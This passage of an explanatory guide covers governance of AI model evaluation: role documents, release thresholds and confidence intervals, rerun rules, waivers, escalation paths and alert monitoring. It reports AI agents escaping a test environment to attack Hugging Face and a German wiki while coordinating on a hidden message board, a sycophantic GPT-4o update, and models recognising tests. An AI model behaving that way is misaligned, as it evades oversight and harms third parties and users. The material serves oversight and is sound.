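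The head of product helps with the test plan because she knows how customers will use the model. Once testing starts, she is only informed, so she can read the report but has no part in writing it. The reviewer is consulted on the decision, so Ruiz has to hear the reviewer's objections but can go ahead anyway. In the last row, the chief risk officer orders the suspension and the operations lead switches the tool off.

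Teams often list too many people in responsibility charts. If four managers are accountable for a release, it is still unclear who answers for it, and if everyone is consulted on everything, the work slows down and people stop reading the drafts. A chart also doesn't show whether people have the means to do their jobs. For example, the head of evaluation could be accountable for the report while the product team controls the only copy of the model.

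### What a role document needs

A role document fills that gap. It sets out a person's mandate, reporting line, budget, access to models and data, power to delay a release, deputy, and protection from the team under test. The hiring company's document for its head of evaluation might read:

> The head of evaluation runs the tests and writes the evaluation report for every model that ranks applicants. The chief risk officer manages the head of evaluation and sets their pay. The chief executive sets the evaluation team's budget each January, and the product team cannot reduce it. The evaluators have the same access to models, instructions and test data as the engineers. The head of evaluation can delay a release by up to ten working days if a required test is incomplete. Priya Nair, the deputy, has the same powers when the head is away. Nobody in the product team can edit a report or close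 an objection. The head of product gives the chief risk officer her written reasons before proceeding over an objection.

The reporting line bypasses Ruiz because an evaluator who reported to Ruiz would have to find fault with their boss's product. Direct access deals with the information problem in the three lines model, since the evaluators can look for themselves instead of waiting for the product team to send files.

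The power to delay a release is much weaker than a veto, but it matters when a launch date is close, because without it the product team can wait until the testers run out of time. Ten days is enough to finish most tests of a hiring model, and the limit stops the evaluators from blocking a release indefinitely by never finishing. The deputy is needed when a release falls during the head's vacation, which is easy to overlook.

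Internal testers can be independent of the product team but not of the company. An employee who owns shares in Anthropic, for example, would fail the independence test that the company sets for outside reviewers, and the same would be true at most startups. The riskiest releases therefore also need an outside reviewer.

### One central team or testers in every product team

An organization can put its testers in one central team or in the teams that build its products. Embedded testers know how customers use the product, hear about changes early, and can often get a fault fixed the same day. But they work to the product team's deadlines and may share its manager. A central team can test every product the same way and notice a fault that appears in several of them, but it may hear about a change only when the model is nearly ready for release.

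Among the criticisms Schuett collects are that people who work too closely with those who pursue profit can come to share their attitude to risk, and that people at a distance may lack the expertise to challenge them. Embedding testers worsens the first problem, while centralizing them worsens the second.

A sensible compromise is to embed testers in the product team during development but have them report to the head of evaluation, and to have a colleague who has not worked with that team run the final test before release. This arrangement costs more, and a company with a single product can skip most of it as long as the product's manager does not also manage the testers.

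### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article.

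Engadget apologized in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for repeating the original story. It now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "disbanded". The Financial Times reported that responsibility for areas including biological and cyber risks had gone to senior staff in existing teams, and Constantin wrote that this was not in dispute. In its statement, OpenAI also listed a leader for AI self-improvement and placed Jain above all three leaders. It is less clear whether these leaders took over their duties from a central team or, as Engadget's version suggests, already had them. The statement does not mention a successor to Scandinaro or specify who now designs safeguards against risks that fall under more than one leader.

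OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on the Financial Times. This is essentially the argument for embedded testers.

Critics saw OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, as putting growth first. Engadget noted that the recent departures of its ethics lead and previous head of safety had already raised that concern. An unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus, although Calcalist links the remark to the wider upheaval rather than to this team.

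The criticism most relevant to roles came from Constantin, who said that no single team now had the whole picture. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an escape involves both hacking skill and a containment failure, so a leader for cyber risk could reasonably regard the containment failure as someone else's responsibility. Jain may well combine the separate assessments, which would give one person the whole picture, but much would depend on the time and staff Jain has for it.

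Who Jain reports to also matters. In July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If Jain reports to that person, a single executive manages both the people who build the models and the people who test them, and may have to choose between a launch date and a worrying result. That arrangement could still improve the tests, since the testers would work more closely with the researchers, but it would increase the need for a reviewer outside that chain of command. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI's testing has become better or worse.

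### What to write down before a unit closes

OpenAI had earlier disbanded its mission alignment team, moving the seven members to other teams and giving their leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam has since left the company, Calcalist reported, and duties that follow a person to a new job can be lost when that person leaves.

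Companies reorganize all the time, so a role document should cover what happens to the role when they do. The rule should apply whenever a duty or a power moves, because managers can always argue that they have not really disbanded a team. The hiring company could add this to its document:

> These rules apply if the company closes or merges the evaluation team, removes its head without naming a successor, or moves any of its duties. Before the change takes effect, the chief executive lists every duty and every open objection, and names the person who will take over each one. Each person accepts in writing and receives the budget, access and power to delay that go with the duty. One person remains accountable for combining the results into a single assessment. The chief executive sends the list to the board and all staff. Until the list is complete, the company releases no model that requires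 a report from the team.

The last rule gives managers a reason to finish the list quickly. Open objections are probably the easiest items to lose, because an evaluator's warning about version 2 may exist only in the files of someone who has since moved to other work. If the company has named the team in a published policy or a contract, it should correct those documents at the same time, so that customers and regulators know whom to ask.

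## When a test result should block a release

Even when roles are clear, a decision owner can receive a bad score and not know whether it should block the release. The evaluation policy can settle this beforehand by stating how much risk the company accepts, what the testers will measure, which result is too high and what happens if the model reaches it.

### From risk tolerance to action

Suppose the hiring company wants to add a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions. The assistant might give a harmful answer, such as telling a pregnant woman not to bother applying. The managers decide to tolerate at most ten harmful answers a month. This is their risk tolerance, but the testers can't use it directly, because they can't count a month's harmful answers before the release.

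The testers therefore need an indicator, something measurable that tracks the risk. They choose the share of harmful answers to a set of questions about pregnancy, disability, age and similar subjects. The company expects 50,000 conversations a month and estimates that 1% of them, or 500, will touch on these subjects. Ten harmful answers in 500 conversations is 2%, so the company sets that as its threshold. Under the policy, a rate above 2% blocks the release until the product team has fixed the assistant and the evaluation team has retested it.

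The policy should include this calculation as well as the threshold, because the estimates behind it may be wrong. If sensitive subjects come up in 5% of conversations, a 2% rate would mean 50 harmful answers a month. The company would have to lower the threshold to 0.4% to stay within its tolerance of ten.

A threshold can also trigger a milder step than a block. For example, a rate above 1% might require the reviewer to read every harmful answer before Ruiz decides.

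### Matching safeguards to the level of risk

How dangerous a model is in use depends partly on its safeguards, so some policies use paired indicators. One indicator measures the risk and the other measures the safeguards, and each level of risk requires a matching level of safeguards. Risk managers often call them a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. The hiring company could write these pairs for its ranking model:

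| Gap between equally qualified men and women | Required safeguard | Evidence that the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | Monthly check of live recommendations | The operations lead has compared each month's figures with the test |
| Above 4%, up to 10% | Pilot only, with a recruiter reading every rejection | Recruiters catch at least 90% of the wrongful rejections that evaluators plant |
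| Above 10% | None is enough, so the company does not deploy the model | Not applicable |

Without the last column, a recruiter who clicked through the rejections without reading them would satisfy the policy.

Frontier developers use the same structure for severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Before deployment, it needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize that risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, so it needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a level and a Safeguards Report on whether the safeguards work.

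Anthropic pairs its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model.

Safeguards are often harder to measure than capabilities. "Sufficiently minimize" sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to judge whether the protections are good enough. A strong safeguard may also fail to cover everything it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Measuring the share of all conversations that passed through the filters would have revealed this gap, but testing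 the filters themselves would not have.

### Four failures in 400 prompts

The 8% gap in Ruiz's model falls in the middle row of the table, but its 95% interval runs from 5% to 11%, so the true gap could be too large even for a pilot. A policy that gives only a threshold doesn't cover cases where the interval crosses it.

The problem is easier to see with the chat assistant and its 2% limit. The evaluators ask it 400 questions and get 4 harmful answers, a rate of 1.0%. Another 400 questions might have produced 2 harmful answers or 7, so they calculate a range of plausible true rates. A common choice when failures are rare is the Wilson interval:

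> limits = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.01 and n = 400, the part before the ± sign is 0.0148 and the part after it is 0.0109. Dividing their difference and their sum by 1.0096 gives limits of about 0.4% and 2.5%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Is the estimate within 2%? | Is the upper bound within 2%? |
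|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 400 prompts | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 40 failures in 4,000 prompts | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.4% | Yes | Yes |

The policy must say which number is compared with the limit. If it is the estimated rate, models whose true rate exceeds the limit will sometimes pass by luck. For example, an assistant with a true rate of 3% has about a 15% chance of giving 8 or fewer harmful answers to 400 questions, which would put it within the limit.

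If the upper bound must be within the limit, a small test will block many good models. With a limit of 2%, an assistant tested on 400 questions could give at most 2 harmful answers, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail about three times in four. With 4,000 questions, it could give up to 62 and would almost always pass. The upper bound is the better rule for serious harms because it gives the product team a reason to run a larger test. The estimate may be good enough for minor faults that the company can quickly correct.

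The policy should also name the formula for the upper bound. Otherwise, a team that wanted to release could choose a formula after seeing the score. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are few failures, but it gives an upper bound of 1.98% for the same 4 failures, so the assistant would pass.

Both formulas leave out some sources of error. They assume that the prompts are independent, but ten wordings of each of 40 questions provide less information than 400 different questions. They also assume correct scoring. If the graders missed half the harmful answers, the true result would be 8 failures, or 2%.

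### Why the policy needs a rule on reruns

Language models often answer the same question differently each time, and a new set of questions adds more variation. A team whose model fails can therefore rerun the test and hope for a better score. If the release decision is based on the estimate, the assistant with a true rate of 3% has a 15% chance of passing one test of 400 questions but a 56% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The team could then report only the pass, without changing any numbers.

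A sound rule would require evaluators to log every run and would allow them to rerun an unchanged model only when a documented fault, such as a server failure, had invalidated the first run. If they repeat a valid test anyway, they should combine the results. For example, 9 failures in 400 prompts followed by 5 in another 400 makes 14 in 800, or 1.75%. The upper bound on the combined rate is about 2.9%, so the assistant still fails if the limit applies to the upper bound.

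The test plan should also set the number of prompts. Otherwise the team can keep adding them and stop as soon as the model passes, which amounts to a series of hidden reruns. After a real change to the model, the evaluators can start a new count, but they need new prompts because the product team may have fixed only the model's failures on the old ones.

### What an evaluation report must state

The decision owner can apply these rules only if the report explains what the score measures. Besides the results and their uncertainty, it should state:

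- The exact model version, with its instructions, settings and tools. A supplier may change a model without changing its name.
- How hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic (2026) keeps the admission on its policy updates page. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the models to be low, but a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe.
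- Which safeguards were on, and what the model could reach. Cybersecurity tests normally run without the protections that ship with released models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Such a test shows what the model can do if its safeguards fail, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. In the four incidents that Anthropic describes, the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into real systems.
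- Who ran the tests, and on what terms. The same applies to outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they relied solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication.
- Signs that the model recognized the test. Testers can report how often it mentioned being in a test and whether it then behaved better. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.
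- What the testers left out. If they asked the assistant questions only in English, a 1% rate says little about its answers in Spanish.

A report with gaps can still support a decision that is limited to what the report covers. Ruiz could release the assistant to English-speaking applicants while the evaluators prepare a Spanish test.

### Waivers

Sometimes a company wants to go ahead without meeting a requirement. A waiver is a recorded, time-limited permission to do so. Ruiz did not need one for the hiring model's pilot, because the company's rules already allowed a pilot with human review above the 4% limit. She would need one to let a customer use the model for a type of job that the evaluators had not tested:

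> The chief risk officer granted Waiver 3 on 10 March at the request of Ana Ruiz. The policy requires a separate bias test for warehouse jobs, which will not be ready until 2 April. One pilot customer has to fill 40 warehouse jobs before then. The customer may use the hiring assistant if two recruiters read every application, including those the model recommends. The head of evaluation objects because nobody knows how large the gap is for these jobs. The waiver expires on 10 April, when the operations lead will switch off the model for warehouse jobs unless it has passed the test.

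Ruiz can ask for a waiver but can't grant it, because she wants the release. The last sentence of the waiver matters because an expiry date has little effect unless someone must act when it arrives.

This waiver covers a missing test. A waiver for a failed test is more serious because the company already knows the result exceeds its own limit, so the policy might let only the chief executive or the board grant one. For the worst harms, it might allow no waivers.

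Safety frameworks have provisions that resemble waivers. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI's announcement sets no expiry date for the adjustment, and a competitor's safeguards could stay weak for years.

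Such clauses can also become broader in later versions. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version allowed this if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

Repeated waivers do similar damage without anyone changing the text. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that a manager had waived a launch restriction on the booster joints six times in a row before the fatal flight. The senior officials who approved that flight did not know about the restriction or the waivers. Each safe flight made the next waiver easier to justify, although the joints were no safer.

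A company can keep waivers from becoming permanent by allowing each one to be renewed at most once. After that it must meet the requirement, stop using the model or openly change the policy. The chief risk officer should also report the number of waivers to the board. If nine of the last twelve releases needed one, the written policy no longer describes how the company works.

Changing the policy openly is better, but it can still reward a breach. Anthropic once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and the longer interval would prevent rushed work. Those are fair reasons, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given them before it missed the deadline.

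### Anthropic's move from listed requirements to written arguments

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows beforehand what will block a release. Some developers now doubt that fixed thresholds work for severe risks, and prefer to judge a written argument about each model or group of models. Anthropic has moved furthest toward this approach.

Anthropic's early policies paired capability thresholds with lists of required safeguards. In May 2025, version 2.2 still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

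In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic kept thresholds for capabilities but stopped listing the controls that future models would need. Instead, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. It does promise to keep protections at least as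 strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This resembles the assistant with 4 failures in 400, except that Anthropic could not simply add more prompts. It chose the cautious reading and applied the safeguards.

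Another reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

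The old rules may also have distorted the assessments. GovAI notes that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### What the Risk Reports contain

Under the new policy, Anthropic makes its arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. According to Anthropic, each report must contain:

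- The threats it considers, and how it chose them.
- Test results and other evidence about each model.
- The safeguards in place, and how well they work.
- The risk that remains for each threat and overall.
- Whether the benefits justify the risk, and why.
- Plans for further monitoring and safeguards.
- Changes or lapses in safeguards since the last report, missed safety goals, and a review of decisions to deploy models internally.

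If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, it must also explain that comparison and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from new types of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three threats as very low or "very low but not negligible". It concluded that the company's work passed a cost-benefit test for society. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, The Next Web reported.

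The August report supports that rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Critics can therefore challenge a particular claim, as Zvi Mowshowitz does in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehavior, but Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice its models breaking into real websites during tests until it searched old records. He also complains that Anthropic concedes some objections without changing its conclusions, but credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

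### Can a written argument stop a release?

The main objection to Anthropic's change is that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. GovAI thinks this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more attention than admitting in a published report that the risk is high. GovAI also fears that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

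GovAI's overall view nevertheless became more positive as it studied the policy. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. It suggests that Anthropic could have added firmer commitments with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level.

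Mowshowitz argues that a company should honor a threshold even when it thinks a case should not count, since people under pressure to release will find reasons to make an exception. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

Anthropic's recent changes show why both sides have a point. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new types of weapons in May. Anthropic wrote that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stays constant, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. There are reasons for that choice, but changing a threshold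 twice in four months leaves little of the predictability that makes fixed thresholds attractive.

Whether a release decision should rest on a fixed limit or a written argument depends largely on what the company can measure. The hiring company can ask its assistant thousands of questions and compare the answers with real use, so it has no good reason to replace its 2% limit with a written argument. Nobody can measure how often a model causes catastrophes, and a biology test is only an indirect sign of that danger, so an argument that combines several kinds of evidence makes more sense than a fixed limit in that case.

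No single test result has to defeat an argued case for release, which is a weakness. A developer could correct much of this by writing down, before testing, which findings would make it withdraw the case. If the case depends on monitoring, for example, the developer could plant 50 examples of serious misbehavior in its records and agree to block the release if the monitors miss more than one.

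## How findings reach people who can act on them

A result above the threshold can block a release only if someone with the power to stop the release learns of the result in time. The person who finds the problem is often a tester several levels below the decision owner. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority because it needs a decision that the finder cannot make.

### Escalation, routine reporting and whistleblowing

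Evaluators send routine reports on a schedule, and the recipient doesn't have to reply. The hiring company's evaluators, for example, might send the chief risk officer a monthly table of the chat assistant's harmful answers. An escalation follows a specific event and goes to a particular person, who has to answer by a deadline. A tester who learns on the 3rd that the assistant gives dangerous advice should escalate it rather than wait for the table on the 30th.

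Escalation should be an ordinary part of a tester's job. If testers need courage to escalate a finding, they will do it too late or only for the most obvious problems. Whistleblowers, by contrast, go around their managers to the board, a regulator or the press, because the normal route has failed or they have reason to distrust it. They often take a personal risk, which is why some companies and laws offer protected or anonymous channels.

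### The parts of an escalation path

A written escalation path should specify:

- The trigger, such as any result above a threshold, any leak of personal data, or any sign that a model has got around a restriction. It should not require proof of harm, which can take weeks to establish.
- The first recipient, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
- The deadline for an answer, in hours for severe findings.
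- The next level, which receives the finding if the first recipient confirms it, disputes it or does not answer.
- What happens to the release in the meantime.
- Who may close the matter. This should not be someone who wants the release to go ahead.
- What goes into the record, including the finder's original words and the time of each answer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways the company may learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. A separate response plan governs how staff rate the incident and whom they notify. The framework sets no internal deadlines and does not specify who may close an incident. The response plan may cover both, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

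### A severe finding two days before launch

Suppose the hiring company plans to launch its chat assistant on Thursday at 9:00. On Tuesday at 9:00, a tester asks the assistant about an application, and it describes another applicant's disability. The tester files the finding, which immediately puts the launch on hold.

| Level | Who | Deadline | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of evaluation, or Priya Nair as deputy | Tuesday 11:00 | Repeats the test and rates the finding. A severe rating sends it to Ana Ruiz, with a copy to the chief risk officer. |
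| 2 | Ana Ruiz, head of product | Tuesday 15:00 | Postpones the launch or proposes a fix. Cannot change the rating or lift the hold. |
| 3 | Chief risk officer | Tuesday 18:00 | Lifts the hold if the evaluators confirm that the fix works. |
| 4 | Chief executive | Wednesday 12:00 | Settles any remaining disagreement and sends written reasons to the board. |

By 10:30 the head of evaluation has reproduced the leak in 3 of 20 attempts and rated it severe. At 14:00 Ruiz proposes a filter that her engineers can finish overnight. The head of evaluation doubts it will catch every wording, and at 17:30 the chief risk officer keeps the hold in place. Ruiz has promised two customers a Thursday launch, so she takes the matter to the chief executive.

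On Wednesday at 11:00 the chief executive approves a smaller launch for Thursday. The assistant will answer general questions, using a version that the evaluators have already tested and that has no access to applicants' files. The full version stays on hold until the filter has passed its own test.

The early deadlines made this compromise possible because the path ends 21 hours before the launch, which leaves time to switch versions and warn the customers. If the chief executive had heard about the leak at 8:00 on Thursday, the only options would have been to launch with it or cancel.

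### What silence should mean

Suppose instead that the chief risk officer is on a flight on Tuesday evening and never sees the message. If silence means "proceed", the hold lapses at 18:00 and the assistant launches on Thursday with the leak, although nobody has approved it. If silence means "hold", the finding goes to the chief executive and the launch stays blocked until someone answers. Ruiz then has a strong reason to get an answer, and she is better placed to do so than a junior tester.

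Missed deadlines are common enough for the choice of rule to matter. If Ruiz, the chief risk officer and the chief executive each independently miss one deadline in ten, at least one of them will miss a deadline for 27% of severe findings. Those findings could lapse without a decision under a "proceed" rule, while a "hold" rule would cause delays.

A "hold" rule allows a mistaken tester to stop a launch. In this path the mistake should delay the launch by about two hours, because the head of evaluation has to repeat the test within that time. For minor faults, such as clumsy wording, the company could reasonably proceed if nobody responds.

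The rule can also backfire when the release is meant to fix a problem. If the current version of the assistant is leaking data and the new version stops the leak but has a different fault, holding the release lets the leak continue. The chief risk officer should then be able to choose the less harmful version immediately, or switch off both.

### An expert's unease and the GPT-4o update

A leak is much easier to escalate than a feeling that something is wrong with a model whose scores are all good, because a leak is easy to describe and count.

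OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week after the release, OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

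OpenAI also has experts who spend time talking to each new model. Some were concerned about the update's tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

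The testers' unease reached the decision-makers, who gave it too little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress.

The A/B test was also a weak check on flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and it used the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. Users who enjoy flattery would have pushed the model toward it in training and then improved the model's results in the test.

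OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned early trials of some updates with volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI did not specify how much unease is enough to block a launch or who decides.

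The hiring company could ask its expert testers to write "release" or "hold" before they see the scores, so that they don't dismiss their doubts because the scores are good. Anyone who writes "hold" would attach three conversations that seemed wrong. Because a company can't stop every release that makes one tester uncomfortable, the release would wait only if two testers independently chose "hold". It would wait up to three working days while the evaluators tried to turn the complaint into a test.

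This might not have caught the GPT-4o problem, because the testers had complained about tone and style, so evaluators could have tested for the wrong thing. But trying it would have taken little effort, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### When the finder works for the launch manager

An engineer on Ruiz's team might find the leak. Ruiz sets the engineer's pay and wants the launch to go ahead, so the engineer may mention the problem quietly or wait for someone else to find it. The path should let the engineer file the finding directly with the head of evaluation. Ruiz gets a copy at the same time and can add comments, but she can't edit or withdraw the finding.

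Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also argue that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on whether the decision goes through. That is hard to arrange in a small company, but someone other than Ruiz could at least review the engineer's pay for that year.

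Staff also need to know what they may raise and with whom. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which rules apply. The letter gives one side of a dispute. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may raise will probably report less.

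### Summaries that soften on the way up

Busy executives need short summaries, and each summary can lose something:

| Author | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tester | In 3 of 20 attempts, the assistant told me about another applicant's disability. We should not launch. |
| Head of evaluation | The assistant sometimes reveals other applicants' data. |
| Head of product | We are fixing a privacy issue that affects some questions. |
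| Chief risk officer | Privacy: amber. Fix under way. |

Nobody in this chain has lied, but the chief executive is now told only about a routine repair, and not about the disability, the failure rate or the tester's recommendation.

The simplest remedy is to keep the tester's original wording, up to a hundred words, at the top of every later version. Managers can add their views underneath. The tester should also see the final summary, and be able to correct it, before the chief executive acts on it. This takes a few minutes and makes it harder to tone down a warning, whether deliberately or out of politeness.

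### Findings after release

After a release, a hold is no longer possible, so the escalation path should include other actions, such as restricting a feature or restoring the previous version. It should also state who can order them on a weekend.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fast response depended on having an older version ready and people available who could order the change.

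Outsiders may be the first to notice a problem, so they also need a first point of contact. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of flaws in its systems, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson replied that the company acts on such reports immediately, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

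Findings may also need to reach people outside the company. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes unauthorized activity by OpenAI's agents on a German programming site in May 2026. Two outside researchers discovered it in late August by searching the web. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had not made it public. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the events closely paralleled those before the attack on Hugging Face, so other companies could have used the warning. An escalation path should therefore name the person who decides whether to tell the people affected, the public and, within any legal deadline, the authorities.

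### Too many alerts

Automatic monitoring can produce more alerts than anyone can investigate. Suppose 10 of the hiring assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations contain a harmful answer, and a monitor catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. The monitor would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about one alert in 57 would be real. Staff who have just dismissed fifty false alarms are likely to dismiss the next alert too.

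A stricter setting might catch 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. Staff would get about 57 alerts a month, and one in eight would be real, but the monitor would miss three harmful answers instead of one. The company could use the sensitive setting for the worst harms, with enough staff to check every alert, and the stricter one for everything else. Each month the reviewer could reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts to check whether staff had dismissed them too quickly.

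Minor alerts can also add up to a serious problem. A company could treat three minor alerts with the same cause within sixty days as one severe finding. Someone has to be responsible for comparing alerts, since each person on duty may have seen only one.

### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July 2026

The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face show what can happen when nobody makes that comparison. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay a brief account from a UN scientific panel, which found that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes further signals in between:

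| Date | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
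| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a service that the tests relied on. Responders found that agents had compromised it. | Staff took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on OpenAI's own data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved. | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July. |

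The on-call staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but more than a week later the leaders above them did not. The information apparently stopped with the on-call staff, who had answered the narrower question of whether one test should stop. Suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, which makes their answer easier to understand. Under the hiring company's escalation path, however, the forbidden internet access in May would have been a trigger by itself, because it showed that a model had got around a restriction.

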